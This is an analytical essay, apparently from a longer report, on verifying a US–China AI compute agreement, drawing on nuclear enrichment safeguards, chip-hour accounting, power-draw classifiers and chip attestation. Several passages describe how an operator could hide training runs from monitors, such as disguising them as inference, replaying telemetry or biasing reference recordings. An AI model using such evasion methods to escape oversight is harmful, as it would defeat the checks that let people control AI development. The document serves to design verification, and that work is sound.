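Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, put chip location and chip use in separate articles of their draft agreement. Article V, on location, would give each state 120 days to find all its groups of chips above the 16-H100 limit and move them into declared facilities. Each state would give a new international technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available and details of the connections between them, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction, so a state could not remove chips from the register just by reporting them broken.

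Under Article VII, states would accept continuous checks on what the chips are doing. These could include on-site inspectors, power and network measurements, declarations of the work and re-runs of declared jobs. The notes to the article compare monitoring a data centre's perimeter with Cold War inspections of missile factories, where inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles but not enter the site. Scher and colleagues think perimeter monitoring would give only "some clues" about the computation, and that reasonable assurance would require a combination of the other methods.

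Under the draft's articles, if the technical body decides that its methods cannot provide enough assurance about a facility's chips, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to the draft, states simply that the facility must shut down. In effect, a hall with intact seals but no reliable evidence of its workloads moves to the first row of the table, where seals on the power switches can show compliance. The risk of shutdown gives the operator a reason to help develop better checks. It also makes the technical body's judgement very important. Either the United States or China could veto the body's decisions under the draft, so a state could try to block the shutdown of its own halls.

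Military and intelligence facilities pose a further difficulty. The draft would give inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated methods there. Governments might refuse to sign without this kind of concession, but these may also be the sites where a state has the strongest reasons to break the rules and the best excuses for keeping inspectors out.

Before a training run that needs advance approval, the developer would have to hand over the run's code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. This information is exactly what distinguishes a permitted run from a prohibited one. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only approved techniques, and both would have to agree in writing before the run began. Verifiers would still have to make sure that no other training run was hidden among the hall's inference work.

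The draft concentrates on training partly because Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. They judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for such use to matter much. They warn that if an agreement came into force after more capable models already existed, verifiers would also have to monitor what people do with the permitted ones, which might be impossible.

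## How nuclear inspectors dealt with the same gap at enrichment plants

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for ordinary power reactors needs up to about 5%, and bomb makers usually want more than 90%. Gas centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 collect near the centre. One centrifuge raises it very little, so engineers pipe thousands together into cascades, in which each stage passes richer gas to the next.

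According to a paper the IAEA published around 1980, the operator of an enrichment plant can choose between a high output at low enrichment and a low output at high enrichment. To switch to high enrichment, the operator connects more stages in series and runs fewer machines side by side. Uranium at 5% has already had 78% of the enrichment work it needs to reach 90%, according to *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010). The number of centrifuges in a sealed hall therefore limits how much enrichment work the plant can do, as the number of chips limits FLOP, but it does not determine how highly enriched the plant's product is.

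### The plan to stay outside

At first, inspectors expected to stay out of the cascade halls, because centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and a state that obtained them could build its own enrichment plant. An IAEA working group that met in Vienna in June 1972 therefore called for methods that inspectors could use at the perimeter. The American laboratory Los Alamos developed and tested some of these methods, and *Perimeter Safeguards Techniques for Uranium Enrichment Plants* (Fehlau and Chambers, 1981) describes them.

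One device was a doorway that detected radiation from uranium carried through it. The designers wanted it to detect about 10 grams of uranium-235. They expected their first version, which had detectors on one side only, to catch 150 to 300 grams just half the time, because the carrier's body shielded the uranium. They added a second row of detectors. Packages were harder to check. The laboratory investigated seven automatic methods, and none was entirely satisfactory, because each either revealed secrets of the centrifuge design or could fail if someone packed shielding around the uranium.

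The IAEA's paper describes how a perimeter system would have worked as a whole. A state could ask for its cascade hall to count as a "black box". Inspectors would seal or film every entrance, and would weigh and sample all the uranium that went in or came out. The paper's case for this plan was that a switch to high enrichment would always show in the quantities. Centrifuges neither create nor destroy uranium, so the total amount and the amount of uranium-235 must both balance:

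feed × (feed enrichment − waste enrichment) = product × (product enrichment − waste enrichment)

Suppose a plant takes in natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves 0.34% in its waste, which the industry calls tails. From 1,000 kilograms of feed, it can make about 80 kilograms of uranium at 5%, or about 4 kilograms at 90%. An inspector who weighed the cylinders would notice the difference.

Weighing uranium at the perimeter worked only if all of it passed the inspector's scales. An operator who secretly brought in extra feed and took out the product could keep the declared quantities in balance. The perimeter therefore had to stop even small amounts. The IAEA's threshold for concern, which it calls a significant quantity, is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to 20% or more. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American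 national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that operators turned inspectors away from the Dutch plant at Almelo. He says that from outside, inspectors could not give any assurance that the plant was not enriching to higher levels. He was speaking years later and had been a party to the dispute, but his judgement fits the trouble Los Alamos had with packages.

### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

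The disagreement over access delayed a standard inspection approach for more than a decade, according to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017). In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) started a project with the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, to settle the disagreement.

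The American contribution, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), examined many compromises between full entry and none. The researchers considered 290 combinations of instrument, location, purpose and degree of access for a plant planned in Ohio. They judged 84 practical and condensed these into ten strategies. In the most intrusive, inspectors would carry radiation detectors through the hall every week or month. In others, detectors would sit on the roof or take readings through ports in the wall, or plant staff would take the inspectors' sealed instruments inside while the inspectors waited. The researchers postponed studying approaches without access until a later stage of the project, and stressed that nobody had yet established whether any of the ten would work.

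Inspectors rejected a plan to have a plant employee carry a video camera to places they chose, because it depended too much on the operator. The employee could have filmed the wrong place or the wrong machine. Even the strategies that relied on remote detectors might need occasional visits to confirm that their assumptions still held.

On 4 February 1983 the project chose limited-frequency unannounced access, in which inspectors would enter the cascade halls a limited number of times, without warning, and do the rest of their work outside. Menzel reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that the participants considered this the best solution for commercial plants in states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The project concluded that the combination met the International Atomic Energy Agency's objectives efficiently and minimised the risk of revealing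 sensitive information, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards*. It also wanted the same rules for every country with the technology.

Limiting the number of visits gives inspectors fewer chances to learn how the machines work, but it also makes them less likely to detect misuse. Keeping the visits unannounced makes up for some of this, because an operator who knew the date could put the pipes back beforehand. If a plant made bomb material for 30 days and inspectors came on six random days a year, the chance that at least one visit fell within the 30 days would be about 40%, and with twelve visits it would be 64%.

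Agreement was difficult even among friendly governments. Walker found that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch, their partners in the Almelo plant, would make their own deal with the inspectors. The result did not become universal either, and in 2010 Boyer and colleagues noted that the IAEA used different approaches at the plants in China, Brazil and Iran. The United States and China would have to negotiate access to their data halls with much less trust than the six governments had.

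### What each measure detects

Inside the hall, inspectors compare the pipework with the operator's drawings. According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for plant designers, they look for changes to the cascades, additional valves, and points where someone could feed in or withdraw gas without declaring it. They can also check the gas itself. *Application of the Limited Frequency-Unannounced Access Strategy Measurement Technology* (Swindle, 1985) describes a detector that an inspector holds against a pipe to check whether the uranium inside is enriched above 20%. The detector measures only the gas in the pipe at that moment.

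Material accounting covers the months between visits. The operator keeps records of every cylinder, and the IAEA aims to have all receipts and shipments available for checking and to verify a random sample of at least 20% of the flow. This can reveal that declared uranium is missing, but the larger the plant, the more must be missing before the accounts are likely to show it. Boyer and colleagues assume that the operator's yearly balance is accurate to 0.2%, which is very good for an industrial process. In the smallest plant they model, an operator who diverted about 39 kilograms of uranium-235 would have a 50% chance of triggering an alarm. In the largest, which does 18 times as much enrichment work, the operator could divert about 660 kilograms with the same chance of an alarm. The significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is 75 kilograms, so this is almost nine times that amount.

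Boyer and colleagues point out that the 1983 approach also did not address undeclared feed. The IAEA later added a "mailbox" in which the operator records its uranium stocks and movements as they happen and cannot change the entries afterwards. Inspectors arrive at random and compare the cylinders on site with the latest entries. An operator processing undeclared feed would have to hide the extra cylinders all the time, not just before a scheduled inspection. The IAEA and the operator tested this successfully at the Gronau plant in Germany.

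Swipe samples can reveal what happened before the inspectors arrived. Since 1996 inspectors have wiped surfaces in cascade halls with cloths and sent the cloths to laboratories that can measure the enrichment of tiny uranium particles. Leaks too small to matter to the operator leave such particles on floors, pipes and equipment, where they can remain for years. A particle enriched to 60% in a plant that has declared a maximum of 5% needs an explanation. It might have come in on second-hand equipment, so a positive swipe usually leads to further investigation. Swipes also cannot show how much enriched uranium the plant made.

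Online enrichment monitors are detectors fixed to the pipes that carry gas to and from the cascades, and they measure enrichment between inspectors' visits. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays at a characteristic energy of about 186 kiloelectronvolts, so the count of those rays, together with the gas pressure and temperature, gives the enrichment. If the operator switched to high enrichment, the reading would change during the switch. A monitor covers only its own pipe, so inspectors still have to look for pipes that bypass it.

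### Stored and running centrifuges in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used both seals and process monitoring. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. The deal let it enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% with roughly 5,000 of them for ten years, and required it to put most of the others into storage under IAEA monitoring.

Containment and counting were nearly enough for the stored centrifuges. A centrifuge that is disconnected from its pipes and locked in a storeroom enriches nothing, so inspectors only had to check that it was still there. A data hall with its power switches sealed in the off position is similar. The running centrifuges needed much more, so the deal with Iran gave inspectors regular access, allowed them to use online enrichment monitors, and capped the country's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process.

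The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. In April 2021, according to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*, inspectors verified that Iran was using centrifuges to enrich uranium from 5% to 60%. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) puts Iran's installed capacity at about 58,800 units of enrichment work a year, of which about 43,800 were in use. If Iran had agreed to keep the unused quarter idle, inspectors could have used seals to verify that it did, but they could learn what the rest was producing only by measuring the uranium.

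### Where the comparison with computing fails

An enrichment plant takes longer to convert than a data hall. In its paper from around 1980, the IAEA expected that rearranging a centrifuge plant would take considerable effort, although according to the 2019 guide, some plants could now make highly enriched uranium faster than inspectors once assumed. Rearranging a cascade also changes pipes and valves that an inspector can see, whereas DeepSeek moves servers between serving customers and training every day without any visible change.

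A data hall also has no material balance. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and deleting them produces no waste. Chip time is the closest equivalent to uranium, because an hour a chip spends on one job is not available for another. Verifiers can try to balance those hours against the jobs the operator declares. But while they can weigh a uranium cylinder themselves, they can check a finished job only against whatever records somebody kept of it.

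Computation may leave no lasting trace, which makes this worse. A chip's working memory holds data only until another program overwrites it or the power goes off. Drives keep data longer, but an operator can wipe or replace them. Some evidence may survive, such as a forgotten copy of the weights or what the staff remember, but inspectors cannot count on finding it as they can hope to find uranium dust at an enrichment plant.

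Random visits are therefore much less useful at a compute facility. The inspector's hall needs only 2.9 days for a run of 10^24 FLOP, so six random visits a year would have about a 5% chance of catching it, compared with 40% for the month of illicit enrichment. If she arrived a week late, there might be nothing left to find, and even during the run the racks would look the same as usual.

A computation has to be recorded while it runs, in a form that the operator cannot change later. The IAEA's mailbox is a precedent for such a record, and cryptographic commitments, which fix a record without revealing it, could serve the same purpose in a data hall. But when inspectors open a mailbox, the cylinders are still there to compare with the entries. To check a finished computation, they would need a record detailed enough to run part of it again.

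Such a record would contain what the operator most wants to protect. At an enrichment plant, however, the secrets are mainly in how the centrifuges are built, while much of the evidence is in the pipes, cylinders and gas. The IAEA therefore advises designers to include fixed inspection routes and visual barriers, so that inspectors can see the pipework but not the sensitive technology. The separation is imperfect, as Los Alamos found when some of its package monitors revealed centrifuge designs, but it was good enough for six governments to open their centrifuge halls to inspectors.

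In a data hall, inspectors would need to see the code, training data and weights that the operator wants to keep secret, so a curtain that hid them would also hide whether the run was legal. Swindle's detector could show only whether the gas was enriched above 20%. It could do so through the wall of a pipe because uranium-235 gives off radiation that identifies it, but a chip gives off nothing that reliably identifies the model it is training. A device that made an equally narrow check of a computation would have to read the secret code and data itself. The operator would need to be sure that the device leaked nothing, and inspectors would need to be sure that the operator had not tampered with its result.

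## Declaring workloads and accounting for every chip-hour

Until someone builds such a device, inspectors have to start from the operator's own record of what each group of chips computed and when. They then check that the record is true and that it covers all the time the chips had. They need the seal to check coverage, because they cannot calculate the total chip time without knowing how many chips there were.

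### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues consider four ways an operator could use a large amount of computing to break an agreement. The operator could declare work that it did not do, truthfully declare forbidden work and hope that nobody notices, fail to declare work done in a known hall, or do the work in a hall that inspectors do not know about. Verifiers therefore have a subgoal for each violation.

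| Subgoal | Violation it rules out | What a sealed hall contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work took place as described | A false declaration | Nothing directly |
| Declared work follows the rules | An honest declaration of forbidden work | Nothing directly |
| Known halls did no large undeclared work | Work left off the record | The number of chips, and so the total to account for |
| No large hidden halls exist | Computing in an unknown place | Assurance that the counted chips have not moved there |

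An operator that wants to cheat will pick the violation inspectors are least likely to catch, so the arrangement is only about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of finding a hidden hall but only a 10% chance of noticing undeclared work in a known one. The operator would use the known hall, and better seals would hardly improve the inspectors' chances. It could also split a violation between a hidden hall and undeclared work in a known one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter limit for each subgoal, such as half the agreed amount, so that two small violations cannot add up to a large one.

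### What a declaration contains

Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare their model weights, training code, training data, customers' usage data, intermediate results and how heavily the chips were used. Most of this material can stay with the operator if inspectors receive a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. If an operator hands over the hash today and the file next year, inspectors can therefore detect any change made in between.

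A hash can still let inspectors confirm a guess about what the file is. For example, they could hash a well-known public dataset and check whether the result matches the operator's hash. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random string to the file before hashing it.

The table shows a possible entry for a training run on 2,000 of the inspector's 10,000 chips.

| Item | Example | What inspectors can check |
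|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,000 serial numbers | The chips are in the sealed inventory and had no other job at the time |
| Times | Midnight on 1 March to midnight on 13 March | No hour is missing or appears twice |
| Code | Hash of the training program and its settings | The operator later produces the same program |
| Model | Hashes of the weights at the start, at each save and at the end | Whether the run continued an earlier one |
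| Data | Hashes of the training text, in order of use | The operator later produces the same text |
| Network layout | 250 servers of eight chips, with the speed of each link | How fast the job should run, and which chips could have worked together |
| Computation | 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP | Whether the run stays under the limit and explains its chip-hours |

Inspectors can use the hashes of the weights to add up the computation in a run that was split into several sessions. Otherwise an operator could report a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP as four separate runs of 7.5 × 10^23, each below the 10^24 limit in the draft agreement between the United States and China. If the final weights of one session have the same hash as the starting weights of the next, the two sessions are part of the same run. The operator could change the weights slightly to break the match, but it would then have to explain where the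 new starting weights came from. An agreement could require every run to start either from random numbers or from weights already in the record.

The record also has to cover chips that were idle, under repair or running tests. An operator that had to list only its training runs could leave one out. If every chip needs an entry for every hour, an operator that omits a run has to leave a gap or write a false entry.

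Operators would have to submit their entries promptly, as enrichment plant operators do through the IAEA's mailbox. Cankaya proposes that the operator keep the readable records and give the verifier only signed hashes of them, and that inspectors later demand a random selection of the records. The hashes prove that the operator has not changed the records since submitting the hashes, but the records may have been false from the start. To test that, inspectors need evidence from another source, such as a certificate signed by the chip or a second run of part of the job.

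### What developers already report

Existing law requires much less than this. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The Act also requires developers to document the training time, computing resources and known or estimated energy consumption, and to give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

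These duties concern models rather than chips. The Commission could learn that a model took 10^25 FLOP without learning which hall trained it, or what else that hall did in the same months. A hall of 100,000 chips needs 2.9 days for such a run, about 3% of a 90-day quarter, and the notification would not reveal anything about the other 97%.

The developer also calculates its own FLOP figure, and no inspector compares it with how much computation the hall could have performed. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, an exemption that would matter a great deal to a rival state. The Act helps the Commission supervise companies that sell models in Europe, but it was not designed to show that a government has not trained one.

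### Adding up the hours

Compute accounting applies the material balance of an enrichment plant to chip time:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours explained by verified work

Scher and Thiergart require only that the unexplained chip-hours be too few to carry out a violation, so inspectors must decide how many they can accept.

A hall with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If verified work accounts for 95% of them, 10.8 million are left unexplained. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the unexplained hours could supply about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than the European threshold and about 16 times the limit in the draft agreement.

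| Limit on a training run | Chip-hours needed | Share of the hall's 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.69 million | 0.3% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 3.2% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 32% |

An operator that explains 95% of its chip-hours can therefore rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^25. To rule out 10^24, it would have to explain more than 99.7%. A fixed percentage also allows more unexplained computation in larger halls, so an agreement should set the limit in FLOP. In a hall of 10,000 chips, the same 5% would be only 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

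Inspectors also have to add up the remainders over time, because one run can span several quarters. If 5% is unexplained in each of four quarters, the total is 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is ten times larger if the state has ten such halls and can link them.

How useful the unexplained hours are to a cheater depends partly on how they are spread. The 10.8 million could be 5,000 chips with no entries for the whole quarter, which could serve as a training cluster. They could also be 72 minutes a day on every chip. An operator could train in that time and save the model until the next day, losing a little time with each stop and restart. Gaps of a few seconds on scattered chips would be much less useful, since a large run needs many chips at the same moment. Inspectors should therefore look at where the gaps fall as well as their total.

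### Testing whether the declared work fills the hall

An operator can hide work without leaving a gap in its accounts by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. Suppose it declares a job of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, permitted under terms that predate the limit, and claims that the job ran at 40% utilisation. The job would account for 3.5 million chip-hours. If the chips actually reached 50%, the job took only 2.8 million, leaving 0.7 million unused. At 40% utilisation, those hours are enough for a secret run of 10^24 FLOP.

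Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that verifiers work out how fast an efficient operator could have done the job. They would count the operations in the declared code and divide by the chip's peak speed multiplied by the best utilisation anyone is likely to achieve. Any hours beyond that would be treated as unexplained. This keeps operators from gaining time by claiming to be slow, but it penalises those that really are slow. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware, the type of work and the quality of the software. If an honest operator ran at 40%, a verifier that assumed 90% would treat 56% of its time as unexplained.

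Verifiers could narrow that margin using results from similar jobs and models of how data moves through the chips. Efficiency of about 50% is already common in AI training, according to Baker and colleagues, so assuming 90% for a training run would be needlessly harsh. They also suggest that verifiers help operators reach the assumed efficiency, possibly for payment, since operators would save on power. Some governments would object to giving a rival such technical help, although the rival gains less if it is already at 50%.

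Power meters provide an independent check. Verifiers could estimate the number of operations from the energy a hall used, then compare it with the number in the declared work. In training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, so they perform more operations than the model requires. An agreement would have to cap this recalculation, or an operator could use it to explain any excess operations.

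Another approach is to compare power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. Chips draw a lot of power while they read a user's prompt, less while they generate the answer and little when idle. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes a method for combining these states into expected power curves for a server, a rack or a whole facility. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) supplies power recordings from chips doing fine-tuning and inference under different settings. A single average would lose most of this information. *Minos* (2026), a study of computing clusters, found that an AMD chip running a language model had power spikes throughout, while the same chip running a scientific program mostly sat near idle, with occasional large bursts.

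Engineers developed these methods to plan power supplies and save energy, for operators with no reason to mislead them. A prover can choose how its chips use power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter could miss if the operator took advantage of this. Their model of a chip's power is:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

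The overhead includes idle draw and cooling. The meter shows only the total. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the voltage, where the data is stored and the values the chip multiplies, all of which the operator controls.

Suppose the operator declares 10^24 operations, and an honest operator might have spent anywhere from 1 to 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on each. If the operator uses 1 picojoule per operation but inspectors have to accept up to 1.5, it has 5 × 10^11 joules left for hidden work. At 0.8 picojoules per hidden operation, that is enough for about 6 × 10^23 of them. The hidden operations also have to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, although the operator can fit more into that time by using a simpler number format. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit integers as on 16-bit numbers.

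From measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could do at peak speed in the declared format. That figure assumes the operator has every advantage at once, which may not be possible in practice. A schedule designed to keep total energy use consistent with the declared work could hide at least 41%. With the strictest extra checks they considered, which could include re-running the declared work at a known clock speed and voltage, the figure fell to 5.9%.

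Even 5.9% would be a lot of computation in a large hall. At peak speed, 100,000 chips could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and 5.9% of that is 4.6 × 10^25. This is about three times the amount in the earlier example, where 5% of the chip-hours were unexplained but the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. The comparison is rough, because newer chips may behave differently from A100s and hidden 8-bit operations are less useful for training. It still suggests that power readings alone could not enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP in a hall this size. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot confirm.

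The meter's position also affects the error. A few standard meters can cover a whole hall, but their readings include fans, pumps and network switches, whose power use inspectors have to estimate and subtract. A sensor on each chip avoids most of that error but would mean installing thousands of small devices, possibly inside redesigned servers. Baker and colleagues mention one sensor per rack as a cheaper option for verifiers who can accept a larger margin of error.

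All of these measurements depend on the seal. Inspectors have to know that no hidden cable or unmetered generator feeds the racks and that nobody has moved or replaced the sensors. The operator will worry that the sensors could be used to spy on it, since researchers have reconstructed the design of neural networks from the magnetic field around a chip. Baker and colleagues propose letting the operator examine a random sample of the sensors and having inspectors read the logs on site under the operator's supervision.

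### Recognising training from its power use

Verifiers could also try to identify the type of work from the signal, without a detailed declaration. Total power does not reveal the type. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a utility would notice the load of a site with 10,000 H100s but could not identify it as AI. The pattern of power use over time is more informative.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's data-centre chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Sampling them once a second did not measurably slow the chips, whereas an earlier method that read much more detailed counters made programs take 13 to 54 times as long. Across nine types of chip, the classifier identified training with about 98% accuracy. It caught only 43% of cases in the hardest test, in which the operator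 knew how the classifier worked and mixed inference with low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added weights.

The operator's own software reads these counters, so a dishonest operator could replay the readings from an earlier, permitted job instead of disguising the current one. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it was not trained on. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the weights, because its power briefly dropped while it waited for memory.

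Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to hide training in four ways, such as slowing it down or mixing it with decoy inference. These disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, low-rank adaptation mixed with inference. An extra rule that looked for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule for this disguise, so it may do less well against one they have not thought of.

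A low detection rate in a single recording may be enough to expose a long run, depending on how independent the recordings are. If each five-second recording had an independent 43% chance of revealing the training, an operator would almost certainly be caught within a minute. But the recordings are not independent. A disguise that works on one model may keep working for the whole run, and Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rates varied considerably between models. The operator can also test its disguises on its own chips beforehand.

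Classifiers may also fail when conditions change slightly. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on his own recordings from an H200. The classifier trained on disguises caught all three runs in which training shared a chip with inference, but it also labelled every recording of ordinary prompt reading as training. The classifier trained without disguises mislabelled prompt reading only 2.4% of the time but completely missed the best-hidden run.

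Kimpson's alternative is to check whether the chip is doing the declared work, rather than whether it is training. He fitted a detector only to recordings of the declared work, in this case a small language model reading prompts, generating text or sitting idle. Anything that looked different raised an alarm. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings of hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 training sessions he had hidden between periods of inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

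This method suits compute accounting because it lets verifiers count only the hours that match a declared job. But it needs an honest reference recording, and the operator controls the chip while inspectors record it. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of reference recordings, the detector missed the best-hidden run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still flagged ordinary training, so an obvious test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and then test the detector with training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible.

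At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a hall of 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Kimpson recorded too little data to estimate the rate well, and the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours. Verifiers could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should set off thousands of chips together. But a routine software update might also do that, and the operator would then have to declare the new version and let inspectors record it. Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights. Nobody has shown how the method would work for a service that runs dozens of models and changes them every week.

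A meter outside the hall may be enough to detect very large runs. The chips in a training run calculate and exchange results in step, about once a second, so the hall's power draw rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations with a meter that took at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

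Only one of the eight disguises tested worked well. The operator varied the amount of work in each step so much that the rhythm blurred, which hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, a model trained with the irregular steps also needed about two to nearly four times as much computation to reach the same quality. All the power data was simulated, so a real hall with batteries, cooling pumps and a mixture of customers may be harder to read. Other equipment with a similar cycle would also set off the detector.

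None of these classifiers would expose chips that generate rollouts for a training run elsewhere, because those chips really are doing inference. Comparing their activity with declared work might help if the changing model behaved measurably differently from the approved one, but two versions of a model with the same design would probably draw almost the same power. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues treat classification as a supplement and consider it too coarse to complete any of the four subgoals. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in it if the operator temporarily gives inspectors access to its code, which would provide correctly labelled examples from the monitored chips.

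### Padded work, slow work and non-AI jobs

An operator could also inflate the declared work. It could declare code that includes operations with no effect on the result, run the code without them, and use the chip time it saves for something else. Re-running the declared code would not expose the padding, because the result would be the same. An operator might also declare the same job several times, or claim to have run a large model to produce answers that it obtained with less computation.

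Baker and colleagues propose a check for each of these. Verifiers could reject jobs that nearly duplicate earlier ones, search the code for unused operations, and require the intermediate results of inference as well as the final answers. They could also check whether a model is as capable as its declared training should have made it. Unused operations appear to be the hardest to find, because a determined programmer can make them look useful.

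Work can also be inefficient for good reasons. A chat service that has to answer within a second handles fewer requests at once than one that can wait, so its chips spend more time underused. It also needs spare chips for busy periods. If verifiers credited such a service with only the chip-hours an efficient operator would need, much of its legitimate chip time would be unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that customers could confirm how quickly the service responds. Inspectors could also check declared idle time with a power meter, since an idle chip should draw little power.

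Some halls also run weather models, drug screening or other scientific programs on the same chips. An operator could label a training run as a weather simulation, and a verifier that knew only how to check AI work could not dispute the label. An agreement could require operators to move such programs to ordinary processors, which would be the simplest rule to check but would slow down many of them. Otherwise the verifier needs a test for each type of program. For a simulation, it could repeat the calculation between two saved states. The verifier could also ask whether the work makes sense for the organisation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to spend a billion dollars of computing on weather simulations.

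Inspectors will sometimes find unexplained chip-hours even when the operator is honest. Cankaya warns that false alarms will destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, but that the record will not deter cheating if the operator can blame every mismatch on a fault. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance how to respond when the hours do not add up. Baker and colleagues list possible steps in order of increasing severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and a temporary shutdown of the chips or a partial penalty.

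## Attestation and logging on the chip

Operators and inspectors would have less to argue about if the chips signed a record of their own work. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already do a small part of this through attestation. On request, the chip produces a signed report of its identity and the firmware it has loaded (the low-level software that controls its internal parts). This lets cloud customers check how a rented machine is set up without having to trust the server's owner. Inspectors are in a similar position, because the operator controls the machines they have to check.

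### How a chip proves what it has loaded

An operator could make ordinary software report anything, so attestation starts with parts of the chip that the operator cannot rewrite. During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a secret number and a short, permanent program into the chip. The program runs first whenever the chip powers on. In secure boot, it loads the next piece of firmware only if the firmware carries the chipmaker's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that some devices also refuse firmware older than a version number stored in secure memory. Otherwise, an operator could reinstall an old version with a known flaw.

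As the firmware loads, the chip calculates a hash, called a measurement, of each piece. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's design, the chip combines its secret number with some of these measurements to create the private key that signs its reports. Different firmware would therefore produce a different key.

The verifier then sends the chip a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. The chip has to include the nonce in the report it signs. Otherwise the operator could save a clean report in January and send it again in June, when the chip was running something else.

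Before trusting the signature, the verifier checks the chain of certificates linking the chip's key to Nvidia and confirms that none has been revoked. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as firmware or a group of settings. It also lists the versions of the firmware and the driver, the software the server uses to control the chip. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the verifier uses these versions to fetch a file of approved values from Nvidia, then compares those values with the hashes in the report. If they all match, the verifier assumes that the chip is in the expected state.

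The inspector could challenge all 10,000 chips in her hall this way and compare the answers with her inventory. A non-working replica with a copied serial-number sticker could not answer, because it would not have the secret number.

### What the report leaves out

The attestation report does not depend on the work the operator gives the chip. Two chips with the same firmware and settings will produce identical measurements, even if one is used to answer customers' questions and the other to train a banned model.

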